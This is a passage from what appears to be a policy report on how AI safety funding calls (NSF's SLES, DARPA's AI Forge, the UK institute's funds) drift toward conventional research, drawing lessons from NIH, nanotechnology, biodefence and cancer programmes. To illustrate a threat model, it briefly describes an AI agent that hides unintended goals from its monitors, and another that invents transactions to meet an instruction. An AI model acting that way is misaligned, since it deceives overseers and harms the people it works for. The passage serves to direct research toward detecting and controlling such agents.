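The view that the £4 million should have gone to frontier risk is therefore a complaint about priorities, not evidence of drift. Kyle's claim that the team had always focused on security is hard to reconcile with a funding call four months earlier that suggested research on teaching methods and retraining workers. An analyst who judged the grants by his later statement would wrongly conclude that the funding had drifted.

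The AI Security Institute's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, fit the institute's new name more closely. It opened in March 2025 with the same maximum grant and focused on four security challenges. The institute also asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That condition is meant to exclude conventional work, although an applicant can easily claim to meet it.

### Drafting a narrower label

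A funder who wants a label to stay narrow should start with a threat model, which states what system could cause what harm, and how. A threat model might read, "An AI agent built on a frontier model pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, hides this from the people monitoring it, and causes large-scale damage before anyone can stop it." The label then means research that helps people detect or stop such an agent. Readers are much more likely to agree on what that definition covers than on what "trustworthy AI" covers.

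The next step is to list what would not count, including good research that staff would be tempted to fund. Here the list might include fairness, privacy, vehicle safety and general improvements in accuracy. The British pair of examples is a useful model because both projects address the same problem, so applicants can see where the boundary lies.

Finally, staff should test the definition on about ten borderline projects before they publish it. These are hypothetical.

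| Project | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests for self-driving software | Out | Wrong system |
| Stronger isolation for computers that run AI agents | In | Conventional computer security, but it limits the damage an agent can do |
| A detector for unusual medical scans | Out | Wrong system |
| The same detector, applied to records of an agent's actions | In | It could alert the people monitoring the agent |
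| A bias audit of a frontier model used in hiring | Out | Right system, wrong harm |
| A filter for questions about biological weapons | Out | A frontier risk, but one that needs its own threat model |
| Simple game-playing programs that learn to collude | Unclear | The results may not carry over to frontier models |
| An experiment on whether staff notice an agent's false reports | In | It tests the people who would have to catch the agent |
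| A way to explain a small image classifier | Unclear | It may not work on much larger models |
| A faster way to train AI agents | Out | It improves the agent, not anyone's control over it |

Two or three colleagues who did not write the definition should sort the projects separately. If they disagree, the wording should be revised. If they admit all ten projects, the definition has the same problem as Sartori's "group". Here, both unclear cases depend on whether results carry over to frontier models. The funder could settle them by requiring at least one experiment on a frontier model, which is harder to fake than a paragraph about future systems.

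This procedure has no track record in AI funding, and a narrow definition will exclude some good ideas that nobody foresaw, including theoretical work without experiments. The funder could set aside a small, fixed share of the money for projects that address the threat model in unexpected ways, and state that share in the call.

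## Writing the call for proposals

A careful definition affects research only if it shapes what applicants must write and what reviewers must score. NSF's call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) is a useful test case. It is far more specific than the list of trustworthy AI topics that Congress gave NIST in 2020. Its drafters clearly tried to exclude ordinary machine learning but did much less to exclude ordinary safety engineering.

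NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Applicants could request up to $800,000 over three years for a "Foundation" project, or up to $1.5 million over four years for a "Synergy" project. At each deadline, NSF expected to fund at most five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects. Nine awards at the maximum amounts would total $10 million.

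### What SLES invited and excluded

NSF's opening remark about growing, more capable systems describes frontier models well, but the rest of its argument has little to do with capability. NSF reasoned that a fixed set of test examples gives limited assurance about how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, and that checking every possible input may be impossible. It concluded that researchers should test systems under realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions, monitor them after deployment and, in some cases, inspect a model's internal logic. This advice is equally sensible for frontier models and for less capable systems such as robotic forklifts.

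The target was just as broad, since a learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component. NSF's examples included medicine, courts, finance, high-performance computing, autonomous systems and "cyber-physical" ones, in which computers control physical machinery. Frontier models could qualify under a later clause about "foundational" systems with many downstream uses. NSF also wanted methods that would work on state-of-the-art systems, but those could be in any branch of machine learning.

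Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to make the company's accounts balance, and it does so by inventing transactions. NSF called this kind of failure "competently achieving unintended objectives". It mentioned the failure once, in the introduction to its call for proposals, alongside crashes, wrong predictions and misplaced confidence. A later list of what "safety" could mean included robustness, resilience to rare extreme events and reliability under human error, but not unintended objectives. The list was open-ended, so researchers could still propose work on the subject, but reviewers had no criterion that favoured it.

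NSF also said that SLES would succeed if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. The program could fully meet that standard without reducing frontier risk.

The call has four exclusions. The projects in this table are hypothetical.

| What NSF excluded | A project this rules out | A similar project that stays eligible |
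|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods, applied without attention to safety characteristics | Predicting demand for hospital beds with a standard model | Finding out how badly the model fails in a pandemic |
| Work on learning-enabled systems without a simultaneous focus on safety | A faster route planner for delivery robots | A planner with a proven limit on collisions |
| Safety mainly as a by-product of better standard performance | A more accurate pedestrian detector | A detector that signals when it is unsure |
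| Security against adversaries | Stopping users from tricking a chatbot into helping with a weapon | Stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice by mistake |

None of the exclusions depends on how capable the system is or how severe the harm could be. The last one ruled out some work on frontier risk, which includes misuse by hostile users. NSF gave no reason for this, but it may have wanted to avoid overlap with a centre it had already funded to make machine learning more secure.

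Readers disagreed about what the exclusion of safety as a by-product covered. Supporters who announced the call online said it ruled out research with large side benefits for AI capabilities. One reader replied that the exclusion was narrower, covering only work that makes a system safer solely by making it more competent on standard measures. The reader doubted that it would stop a project that improved a model's situational awareness (roughly, its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or one whose insights were more useful for building powerful AI than for making it safe.

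The reader was right about the text. The clause covers how a project would improve safety, but not its other effects. A team could build a monitor that improves safety directly and also publish a training method that makes models more powerful. To exclude such projects, NSF would have had to ask applicants about side effects separately. The exchange also shows funders that people who support a programme may believe it contains a restriction that its drafters never wrote.

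### Whom the required sections suited

NSF required four labelled sections in every project description. If a proposal lacked any of them, NSF returned it without review. It also told reviewers to evaluate the content of each section, in addition to applying the agency's two usual criteria.

| Section | What applicants had to provide |
|---|---|
| Components | The learning parts of the system, and why they suit it |
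| Rationale | A plain-language account of the "end-to-end" safety plan (one for the whole system), and why its safety properties are critical |
| Safety Plan | The environmental assumptions under which the system is safe, and an at least partly automated way to establish how far the safety properties hold |
| Validation | A plan to demonstrate the guarantees through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems, including scaled-down ones |

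A team working on warehouse robots could fill in this form easily. The component is a neural network that detects people. The safety property is that the robot never moves fast within a metre of anyone. The assumptions are a minimum light level and a maximum walking speed. The validation is a few thousand simulated encounters, followed by trials with a small robot.

A team that wanted to know whether language models hide abilities from their testers would have had more trouble. There is no agreed, precise definition of hiding an ability, and it is hard to state useful assumptions about an environment that includes anything a user might type. The team could have applied, because NSF accepted empirical evidence in place of mathematical proof. But it would have had to propose a way to guarantee safety when it only wanted to learn whether a problem existed.

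The required sections resemble work that three established fields already do. Control theorists prove that a machine stays within limits despite disturbances, roboticists test prototypes, and formal verification researchers prove that software meets a written specification. People in these fields probably found the proposal easier to write, and reviewers from them probably found it easier to judge. This is an inference from the call's wording, and the evidence is mixed because NSF also welcomed statistical methods, testing and research on the internal logic of models. Checking it would require the full list of awards, including those from 2024, and the proposals NSF rejected, which it does not publish.

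The demand for precision also had a real benefit. A reviewer can check a claim that a robot will keep its distance.

### AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA and NSF, working with CAISI, launched AI Forge, a programme with much more specific topics. It began with 15 named challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. These came out of a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The programme's manager, Marge (2026), said in the talk *Frontier AI for National Security* that the companies also help select projects. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

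In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA anticipated projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website.

| | SLES | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | AI in high-stakes settings | AI for national security |
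| Target systems | Anything with a machine learning component | Mostly foundation models and AI agents |
| Attacks by adversaries | Out of scope | One of three research areas |
| Largest project | $1.5 million over four years | $1.5 million over one year |
| First submission | Full proposal with a 15-page project description | Five-page abstract |
| Limit on applications | One per person at each deadline | One per university |
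| Changes to the scope | Same text for both deadlines | New challenges about every six months |

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". On its own, this definition would cover work on almost any better coding assistant, because customers pay for assistants that follow instructions. The individual challenges narrow it unevenly. The challenge on containing AI agents bears directly on frontier risk, while another, on recording where a system's data, code and components came from, extends ordinary work on software supply chains.

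Some of the challenges could also speed up AI capabilities. One that DARPA filed under interpretability is meant to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out scientific research on computers, along with ways to check their results. In another, on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA says the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Unlike SLES, the guide for applicants has no rule against work that improves safety only as a by-product.

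That would be a serious omission in a programme justified by frontier risk, but DARPA and NSF both say AI Forge's working premise is that research in these areas can help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. A project that makes agents dependable enough for the Pentagon to use is doing what the sponsors asked for.

The scope has already changed once. GovSignals lists nine challenges for the second cycle under four headings, the newest of which is AI assurance. The challenges on component records and on continual learning no longer appear under their own names. A new challenge, on controlling autonomous research and experimentation, is closer to frontier risk than either. Frequent revision suits a field that changes this fast, but the next revision could just as easily move the scope away from frontier risk. Revisions also make it harder to check later whether grants fit the scope.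 Projects last 12 months, so DARPA will probably replace the list before a team finishes its work. An analyst therefore needs to keep every version and judge each grant by the one in force when the team applied.

There is no public record of what the first cycle funded. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* describes the cycle as closed. The company's page about the programme counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, and there seems to be no public list of winners. So far, AI Forge shows how an agency can write a more specific call, but not whether doing so changes who gets the money.

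### Safeguards and their costs

A funder who wants its money to keep going to research on frontier risk can write several safeguards into a call. The case for them rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody seems to have compared AI safety programmes with and without them.

The easiest safeguard to add is a required threat model. Applicants would describe the threat in about half a page and say which step in it their research would interrupt. DARPA came close to this in its challenge on corrupted training data, which told researchers to be explicit about the threat models they address. The requirement is hard on exploratory researchers, who may not yet know which harm their results will bear on. An experienced grant writer can also satisfy it easily with a plausible story, so someone must have the power to reject a proposal on the basis of its threat model.

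With a relevance gate, two people who understand the risk decide whether a project addresses it before anyone scores the proposal's quality. Without this step, high marks on other criteria can outweigh a low mark for relevance. Suppose reviewers rate six criteria from 1 to 5 and add up the results. A superb proposal on self-driving cars gets 1 for relevance and 5 for everything else, a total of 26. A good proposal on frontier models gets 5 for relevance and 4 for everything else, a total of 25, so it ranks lower. NSF doesn't rank proposals by adding up marks, but a panel that discusses overall quality can also let other strengths outweigh relevance without noticing.

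Gatekeepers will make mistakes. Suppose 100 proposals arrive and 40 are relevant. If the gatekeepers admit 90 per cent of the relevant proposals and 20 per cent of the others, the panel sees 36 relevant proposals and 12 irrelevant ones. The relevant share rises from 40 to 75 per cent, but the panel never sees four relevant proposals, which may well be the most unusual ones. A funder could admit any proposal that either gatekeeper supports, which would save some of those four but let in more irrelevant work. Screening for relevance also takes expert time because it requires judgement, whereas NSF staff can see at a glance whether a proposal has a section headed "Validation". Applicants will dispute those judgements.

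Paired examples of what is in and out of scope, like those the British institute published, would make the gatekeepers' decisions more predictable. They take a few days of staff time to write. Their main drawback is that applicants copy them, so a funder who describes one attractive project may receive 30 versions of it. Including several pairs from different areas would reduce this problem.

Naming a class of target system would probably have changed SLES more than anything else. If NSF had required an experiment on a frontier model, it could have defined one as a general-purpose model close to the most capable available when the project began. That definition would stay current longer than a list of models or a fixed amount of computing power. Such experiments are expensive, though, and university teams need access to the models. DARPA promises them frontier-scale models and computing power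 through AI Forge, but such an arrangement depends on the goodwill of companies whose products the researchers may criticise.

Splitting the application into two stages lets newcomers apply with less initial work. Teams applying to AI Forge send a five-page abstract, and a governing council invites some of them to a Pitch Day before it picks the winners. The abstract stage is also a good time to screen for relevance, because applicants haven't yet spent weeks on a full proposal. The extra stage takes time, and a live pitch may favor good presenters.

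AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university also moves the first round of selection inside the universities, where administrators may prefer a large, established laboratory to a young group with an odd idea. The funder never sees the abstracts they reject. NSF avoided this problem in SLES by limiting each researcher to one proposal per deadline and setting no limit for universities.

The other safeguards can still fail if the funder has to spend everything. NSF wrote in the SLES call that it would invest the full $20 million, subject to the availability of funds. If good, relevant proposals had totaled only $12 million, staff would have been under pressure to spend the other $8 million on good projects that were only roughly on topic. A call should reserve the right to make fewer awards and hold the remaining money for a later round.

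A foundation can easily leave money unspent. A government agency may lose money that it doesn't commit in time, and legislators may take a surplus as proof that the programme was too large. The agency could name a second programme on frontier risk in advance and send any leftover money there.

### One criterion rewritten

The Rationale section is where NSF came closest to asking why a project mattered. Applicants had to explain their safety plan in plain language and describe why the safety properties were "critical to the learning-enabled system". A team could meet the second requirement by pointing out that a car must not hit pedestrians. A funder concerned with frontier risk could replace the criterion with this one:

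> **Rationale.** Name the frontier model or class of frontier models your project concerns. Describe one way such a model could cause catastrophic harm through misuse, loss of control or large-scale failure. Explain which step toward that harm your research would help people prevent or detect, and what result would show that your approach does not work. If you will experiment on a smaller system, explain why the results should carry over to frontier models and how you will check. We will not review a proposal whose argument would be just as strong if "self-driving car" replaced "frontier model".

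The Virginia project on self-driving software would fail the first sentence of the criterion. A formal verification team could still win a grant, for example by proving that the software around an AI agent cannot give it access to other computers. Researchers from established fields are therefore eligible, but only if they work on the intended problem. Applicants would find it harder to pass the substitution test in the last sentence by adding a paragraph about future systems, because reviewers apply the test to the whole argument.

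The new wording would exclude work on ordinary systems that later turns out to matter for frontier models, and reviewers would disagree about how strong an argument remains after the substitution. NSF would also have had good reason to refuse it for SLES as a whole, because the agency also wanted safer AI in hospitals and courts. A fairer version would apply only to the money that frontier risk had justified, which may have been about a quarter of the SLES budget. NSF would then have had to judge proposals in one competition by two standards, or run two smaller competitions.

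## How existing disciplines take up money for a new mission

When a funder announces money for a new purpose, established research groups are usually the first with a competitive proposal. For example, a robotics laboratory with a test track, six doctoral students and a half-written proposal on collision avoidance could answer a 90-day call for research on "safe AI" by finishing the proposal and adding two pages on trustworthiness. In the same 90 days, a young group that wants to find out whether language models deceive their users may first have to hire staff, find computing power and invent a method. The robotics proposal will probably look stronger, and the laboratory can honestly describe it as safety research, because avoiding collisions makes a machine safer.

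The best evidence that researchers resist changing topic to suit the money comes from medicine and physics, so applying it to AI is an inference. If AI researchers resist too, a funder can't publish a threat model and expect them to reorganise around it, and existing disciplines have more of an advantage.

### What it costs to change topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets medical researchers propose almost any project related to health. It also sets money aside for topics it chooses and announces in requests for applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study.

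Myers compared the text of each request with the past publications of roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave 20.2 million pairs of scientist and request. An algorithm scored how similar the two texts in each pair were, giving extra weight to rare topics that came up often in both. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer, after allowing for the number of rivals each scientist could expect. The ratio of the two effects gives the extra funding that would make up for a less familiar topic.

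To move a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work, NIH would have had to offer about four times as much expected funding. The abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the difference as an extra $1 million a year and calls the move "qualitatively small".

Myers illustrates the distance between projects with a team that has tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project. A trial in rhesus monkeys of a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV is about one standard deviation further away. Most outsiders would call both projects vaccine research, yet the team would want roughly four times the funding to find the second as attractive as the first. A move from research on self-driving cars to research on deception in language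 models looks much larger.

Money had some effect, but in Myers's robustness checks a standard deviation of similarity mattered roughly three to nine times as much as a standard deviation of funding. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A new call therefore draws most of its applicants from the few people who were already working on something very similar.

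Getting researchers to switch topics may take less money in AI. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000, whereas many AI researchers can rent the computers they need. NIH staff also told Myers that they used requests for applications to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may already have disliked those topics, while frontier AI is popular. But Myers also attributes the difficulty of switching to specialised knowledge and personal preference, which cheaper computers would do little to change.

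Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which may have more than offset the extra cost. A funder who pays scientists to change direction may get good research, as long as the offer is large enough.

Researchers who do move can also have less success with their new work. A team that included Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University measured how far 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents departed from their authors' earlier work. Larger departures were associated with more difficulty in publishing, fewer citations and a lower chance of a paper in the most-cited 5 per cent, a pattern the team calls the "pivot penalty" (Nature Asia, 2025).

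The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to a rush into AI safety. Many scientists turned to the virus, and papers about it generally had more impact because so many people wanted the information, but impact fell sharply among scientists whose earlier work was further from the topic. These are correlations, and citations are a poor measure of whether research reduces a risk. Still, a roboticist who expects the same pattern in AI safety has a good reason to keep working on robots and retitle the work as safety research.

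### Fitting the proposal to the funder

Laudel's *The art of getting funded* compares experimental physicists at German and Australian universities, based on interviews with 45 in Germany and 21 in Australia. Shrinking university budgets had made researchers in both countries depend more on outside money. The physicists chose their funders strategically and adapted their research to them, but how they did so differed between the countries because funding conditions differed. Adapting helped only to a limited extent. Success also depended on factors unrelated to a proposal's quality, and money tended to go to groups that already had plenty.

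In a thesis on research funding, Grove (2017) reviews work by Mary Henkel, who drew on 153 interviews with British academics in seven disciplines in the mid-1990s. Some used the funder's language in their applications "without materially shifting their own agendas". Norma Morris, who interviewed biologists in four English university departments, found that experienced scientists expected only a loose connection between the project a funder had approved and the work they carried out. They pooled money from several grants, or used one project's resources to carry out another.

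This flexibility can help a new field as well as deprive it of money. In *Governing Science*, a review of how policy shapes the content of research, Gläser and Laudel (2016) note that researchers often have to "bootleg" money from existing grants to start something new, because funders prefer proposals that build on an applicant's past work. A computer scientist with a grant for reliable image recognition might use a few months of the funding to work on monitoring AI agents. An analyst who looked only at award titles would count that work as conventional and mistake relabelled conventional projects for safety research.

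Gläser and Laudel think relabelling is only part of how scientists respond to targeted money. They have little doubt that such money increases research on the intended topic, and they find that competition for grants pushes scientists towards mainstream, low-risk and applied work. Beyond that, they consider the evidence thin. Many studies rely on scientists' accounts of their own behaviour, and few trace a change in policy through to a change in what researchers discover.

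A 1996 comparison in their review suggests when targeted money works. Loet Leydesdorff and a colleague examined how Dutch and Canadian scientists had responded to national priority programmes. The Dutch used the money to expand the selected specialties, while the Canadians used it to support what they were already doing. The Dutch had more lump-sum funding from their institutions, so they could afford to add new work, whereas the Canadians needed the money to continue existing projects. According to a later study, the Dutch system had also lost this flexibility by 2014. If the same holds for AI, a university laboratory that depends on one grant after another is the least likely to change direction for a new call, even if its members sincerely worry about frontier risk.

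### Nanotechnology

In 2000, the White House announced the US nanotechnology initiative under the heading "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Officials promised the technology would change how people made almost everything, from vaccines to car tires. Much of the excitement came from Eric Drexler's 1986 vision of molecular manufacturing, which relied on tiny machines called assemblers.

The researchers who took up the "nano" label mostly had other interests. Schummer's *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* describes scientists and engineers in almost every discipline applying it to their most advanced work, often without much new in common. By 2003 chemistry was the dominant nanoscience in the United States, with projects on nanoparticles, polymers and single-molecule electronics.

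Chemists openly rejected Drexler's approach to nanotechnology but borrowed some of its glamour. Schummer gives the example of Richard Smalley, who opened a speech about storing energy in carbon nanotubes by comparing nanotechnology's possibilities to civilisation's Christmas list. Universities competed to claim they were leading the revolution.

Drexler complained in 2004 that a much wider definition of nanotechnology had let specialists attach the appeal of molecular manufacturing to unrelated research. He said the leaders of the resulting coalition had then tried to exclude molecular manufacturing itself, partly because they feared that talk of its dangers would threaten their funding.

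The chemists defended themselves by arguing that assemblers would not work. George Whitesides, who studied chemical systems that imitate living ones, made this argument and added that nobody had to fear self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. If the chemists were right, the money went to people who knew what was feasible. Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler twenty years after the initiative began, but this is weak evidence for the chemists' view because they had helped to decide that hardly anyone would try.

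Whether this was drift depends on whose justification for the initiative counts. The White House promised an industrial revolution, and better materials could contribute to one. People who had supported the initiative because they wanted assemblers got very little. The initiative also promised research on nanotechnology's own risks, and auditors later found that some projects counted as risk research had other main aims.

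### Biodefence

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. Congress responded by increasing funding for research to protect Americans from germs that an attacker might use. NIH spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year soon afterwards, most of it through its institute for infectious diseases.

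In 2005, more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of NIH, Elias Zerhouni. They compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005:

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that officials ranked as likely weapons, such as those that cause anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 |
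| Harmless microbes that scientists use as models | 490 | 289 |

The signatories said that NIH was diverting money from diseases that killed far more people and from the basic research that all microbiology depends on. They belonged to an established field and were complaining that the new mission had changed what their colleagues studied, which is nearly the reverse of Drexler's complaint.

Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who led the infectious diseases institute, replied that Congress had added the money for biodefence, so NIH had not taken it from other microbiology. They also argued that the research would help against natural infections. The second argument is a standard defence of relabelled work, but here the funder was using it to reassure the field. The letter's figures can't settle the first point, because they show that grants for other microbes fell but not why. Some of the researchers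 who had studied those microbes may have moved to anthrax.

In later tallies, much less of the biodefence budget was specific to biodefence. Analysts at the Center for Health Security, then part of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, sorted the federal budget for civilian biodefence by purpose. Of about $5.5 billion proposed for 2013, roughly a tenth was for programmes concerned only with biodefence. The rest was for programmes that also had other goals, such as preparing hospitals for emergencies or responding to natural epidemics.

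These figures don't contradict the letter. The microbiologists counted research grants by organism, while the analysts counted whole programmes by goal, and many of those programmes did no research. A vaccine laboratory can study anthrax in a programme that also covers influenza. Even so, quoting only the $5.5 billion would have overstated dedicated spending about tenfold.

Broad purposes have remained common at NIH. Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, but the request for applications that covered a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria, as Myers notes.

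### Cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, after promising an intensive campaign to find a cure. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in six years. Rip and Voß mention this "War on Cancer" as an early example of packaging science under a label with rhetorical force.

One of the institute's largest directed efforts was a programme, begun in 1964, to find viruses that cause cancer in people. Scientists already knew that viruses caused tumours in chickens and mice. If viruses did the same in humans, a vaccine might prevent some cancers. The programme spent tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly through contracts with laboratories that its managers chose.

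In 1974, a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder said it thought researchers had known too little to justify such a narrowly targeted effort. It also found that a small circle of scientists had helped to run the programme while receiving its contracts, and that outsiders had little chance to compete. These insiders were specialists in the mission, not members of an older discipline who had relabelled their work. A funder who tries to stop drift by handing control to a few committed experts can create the same problem.

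The programme did not deliver the vaccine its founders had hoped for, but its defenders point to what scientists learned from tumour viruses. In 1976, a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in birds. This helped show that cancer can begin when a cell's own genes go wrong. Drugs aimed at the products of such genes reached patients about 25 years later. Experience with the same family of viruses also helped researchers identify HIV in the early 1980s.

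This history gives only limited support to the common argument that a funder should back good basic science and not worry about the mission. The useful discoveries came from research on tumour viruses, which was the programme's subject, even though they were not the results the programme was looking for. They are weak evidence for the value of unrelated biology relabelled as cancer research.

### Why AI may be different

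Critics of the original goals in nanotechnology and cancer research said, with some justification, that those goals were scientifically premature. Critics of spending on frontier risk often make the same objection. When established researchers call a new mission unrealistic, their view is partly expert judgement and partly self-interest, and a funder usually can't separate the two from the outside.

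Biodefence is the best evidence that a funder can move an established field. Congress provided a great deal of money, and officials had a list of organisms. A grant either involved anthrax or it didn't, so relabelling other work as biodefence was difficult. AI safety programmes such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems have been far smaller, and they have no equivalent list. "Loss of control" is a possible outcome, so whether a researcher is working on it isn't a yes-or-no question. A threat model is the nearest substitute for a list, but it takes more judgement to apply.

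The private sector also matters much more in AI than it did in biodefense. There was little commercial market for anthrax vaccines in 2001, so NIH could reshape the field almost by itself. In AI, companies build the most capable models, decide who can study them from the inside and compete with universities for the same researchers. Their role could make drift in public funding less harmful, because companies may pay for some frontier-risk research anyway. It could also make drift more likely, because if the people closest to the problem work in industry, the academics who apply for grants will more often be specialists in something else. It is unclear which effect is larger.

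Tumour virology took about 25 years to produce drugs, and patients with cancer could still benefit from them, but a safety method for today's AI models may be obsolete before a four-year grant ends. The argument that conventional work will eventually be useful is therefore weaker for frontier risk than it was for cancer, at least for methods that depend on a particular kind of system. A laboratory with 20 years of experience in an older branch of machine learning has an excellent track record, but because the field changes quickly, some of that experience may not transfer to large language models.

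### The incumbent field in AI safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe in detail the field that existed when large language models became prominent. They searched two indexes of academic publications for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then removed papers that gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive or were useful only in one narrow application, which left 383, mostly peer-reviewed.

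They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The table lists the types from most to least studied, with an example of influential work on each.

| Risk | Example of research |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Detecting inputs that a model is likely to misclassify |
| Lack of monitoring | Checking whether visual explanations of a model's decisions are reliable |
| System misspecification | Making a model forget some of its training data |
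| Lack of control enforcement | Using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | Testing whether a system can learn by trial and error without dangerous mistakes |
| Adversarial attacks | Training models to withstand inputs designed to fool them |
| Non-stationary distributions | Keeping a model accurate when its data change |
| Undesirable behaviour | Designing agents that do not resist correction |

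The least studied risk is the one closest to loss of control. Work on it includes research on corrigibility, which means building agents that let people correct them or switch them off, and on agents that can change their own code. The most studied risk is one that statisticians already know well. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms appeared together, and found clusters around human and social concerns, the safe control of agents, the accuracy of classifiers, and attacks and defences. They see these as extensions of older traditions such as control theory, reliability engineering and computer security, and use the result to argue for an inclusive definition of the field.

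The ranking does not measure how much research bears on frontier risk. Training a language model with human feedback falls in the middle of the table, yet companies use it on their most capable systems. Better monitoring could help people catch a deceptive agent. A paper about outliers could matter too, if its method worked on records of an agent's actions.

The method may also have favoured the winning category. Statisticians have long used "robust" for techniques that tolerate noisy data, so a search for that word will find many papers about noise. Screening the papers for a safety motive only partly solves this problem, because authors can add such a motive to a paper as easily as applicants can add one to a grant proposal.

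Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the peer-reviewed indexes used for their review miss much of the research published by AI companies, on preprint servers and in online forums. People concerned with frontier risk have published much of their work there. The review therefore reveals little about AI safety research as a whole, but it is a reasonable guide to the academic groups that were ready to apply in 2023, when NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call. Many of them studied noise, classifiers and the control of machines in uncertain surroundings, and the call was broad enough to include all of these topics.

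The search ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent work on language models and AI agents. The same team's 2026 comparison of ethics and safety papers drew its safety papers mainly from selected laboratories and researchers, and conventional problems such as overfitting were still prominent. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, but the second weakens the argument that conventional topics dominated the first only because it left out the safety community.

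### Paying people to move

If changing topic is expensive, a funder can spend less by recruiting researchers whose work is already close to the new mission. For example, computer security researchers who study how intruders escape from isolated systems would need to change relatively little to work on containing AI agents. A funder could list a few such specialties before writing a call and advertise to them directly. The risk is that the portfolio then covers only the parts of the problem that are close to an existing specialty.

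Small exploratory grants would make it easier for other researchers to change subject. The biologists in Morris's study complained that they had no money to test an idea before applying for a full grant, so groups that already had results had an advantage. A funder with a $20 million programme could reserve $2 million for 40 six-month grants of $50,000, open only to people who had not worked on the threat model before. Perhaps 10 recipients would produce something worth a full proposal. The other 30 might return to their old subjects, and a legislator could reasonably ask what the public had gained from the $1.5 million spent on them.

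Grant length also matters. A scientist who expects the money to end in three years and a pivot penalty to follow will keep the old line of research going on the side. Longer grants would make a real change of direction less risky, although in AI they could also keep funding work on a problem after it stops mattering.

Funders can also look for relabelling directly. They could ask each applicant for the abstracts of five recent papers and a short answer to the question "What will you do with this grant that your group was not already planning to do?" Staff could then compare the proposal with the papers, using software like the algorithm in Myers's study if there were hundreds of applications. It is a warning sign if the earlier work had nothing to do with frontier risk and the proposal closely resembles it in everything but the introduction. Close similarity is no reason to reject a team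 that already works on frontier models.

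## Choosing reviewers for AI safety proposals

Checks for relabelling help only if reviewers care whether a project is relevant to frontier risk. Reviewers tend to apply the standards of their own field, so an agency that recruits mostly roboticists may fund good robotics research even if it called for something else. Experiments on grant review, nearly all of them in medicine, show that a proposal's score can depend heavily on who reads it.

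### From scores to a ranking

NSF told SLES applicants that three to ten outside experts usually review each proposal, and that program officers choose people who know the fields it covers. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they would rather not have as reviewers. They must also list everyone involved in the project, including unpaid collaborators and advisers. Staff use the list when choosing reviewers, presumably to spot conflicts of interest.

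Matching reviewers to proposals makes sense, but it lets the applicants shape the panel. If 70 of 100 proposals come from robotics and software verification, the program officer will recruit mostly from those fields, and some of those reviewers will probably also score the few proposals on deceptive language models. Established disciplines would then have an advantage in review as well as in applying.

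NIH turns scores into decisions more mechanically than NSF, whose program officers can overrule a panel. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) describes how NIH's standing committees worked at the time. Up to three reviewers scored each application on its significance, innovation, approach, investigators and institution. The committee dropped the weakest third to half, discussed the others and voted on each one anonymously. NIH averaged the votes, ranked the applications and funded them from the top until the money ran out, departing from that order in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

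Averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose five reviewers each score three proposals from 1 to 10, and the funder can afford only one proposal.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for warehouse robots | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Testing whether a language model hides abilities | 10, 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6.8 | 9 |
| A theory of AI agents that accept correction | 10, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 6.0 | 5 |

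The robot project wins, even though three of the five reviewers preferred the language model project. That may be the right decision, because the two reviewers who gave the language model project a 3 may have found a fatal flaw. But you can't tell from the average alone whether they did or just disliked an unfamiliar topic.

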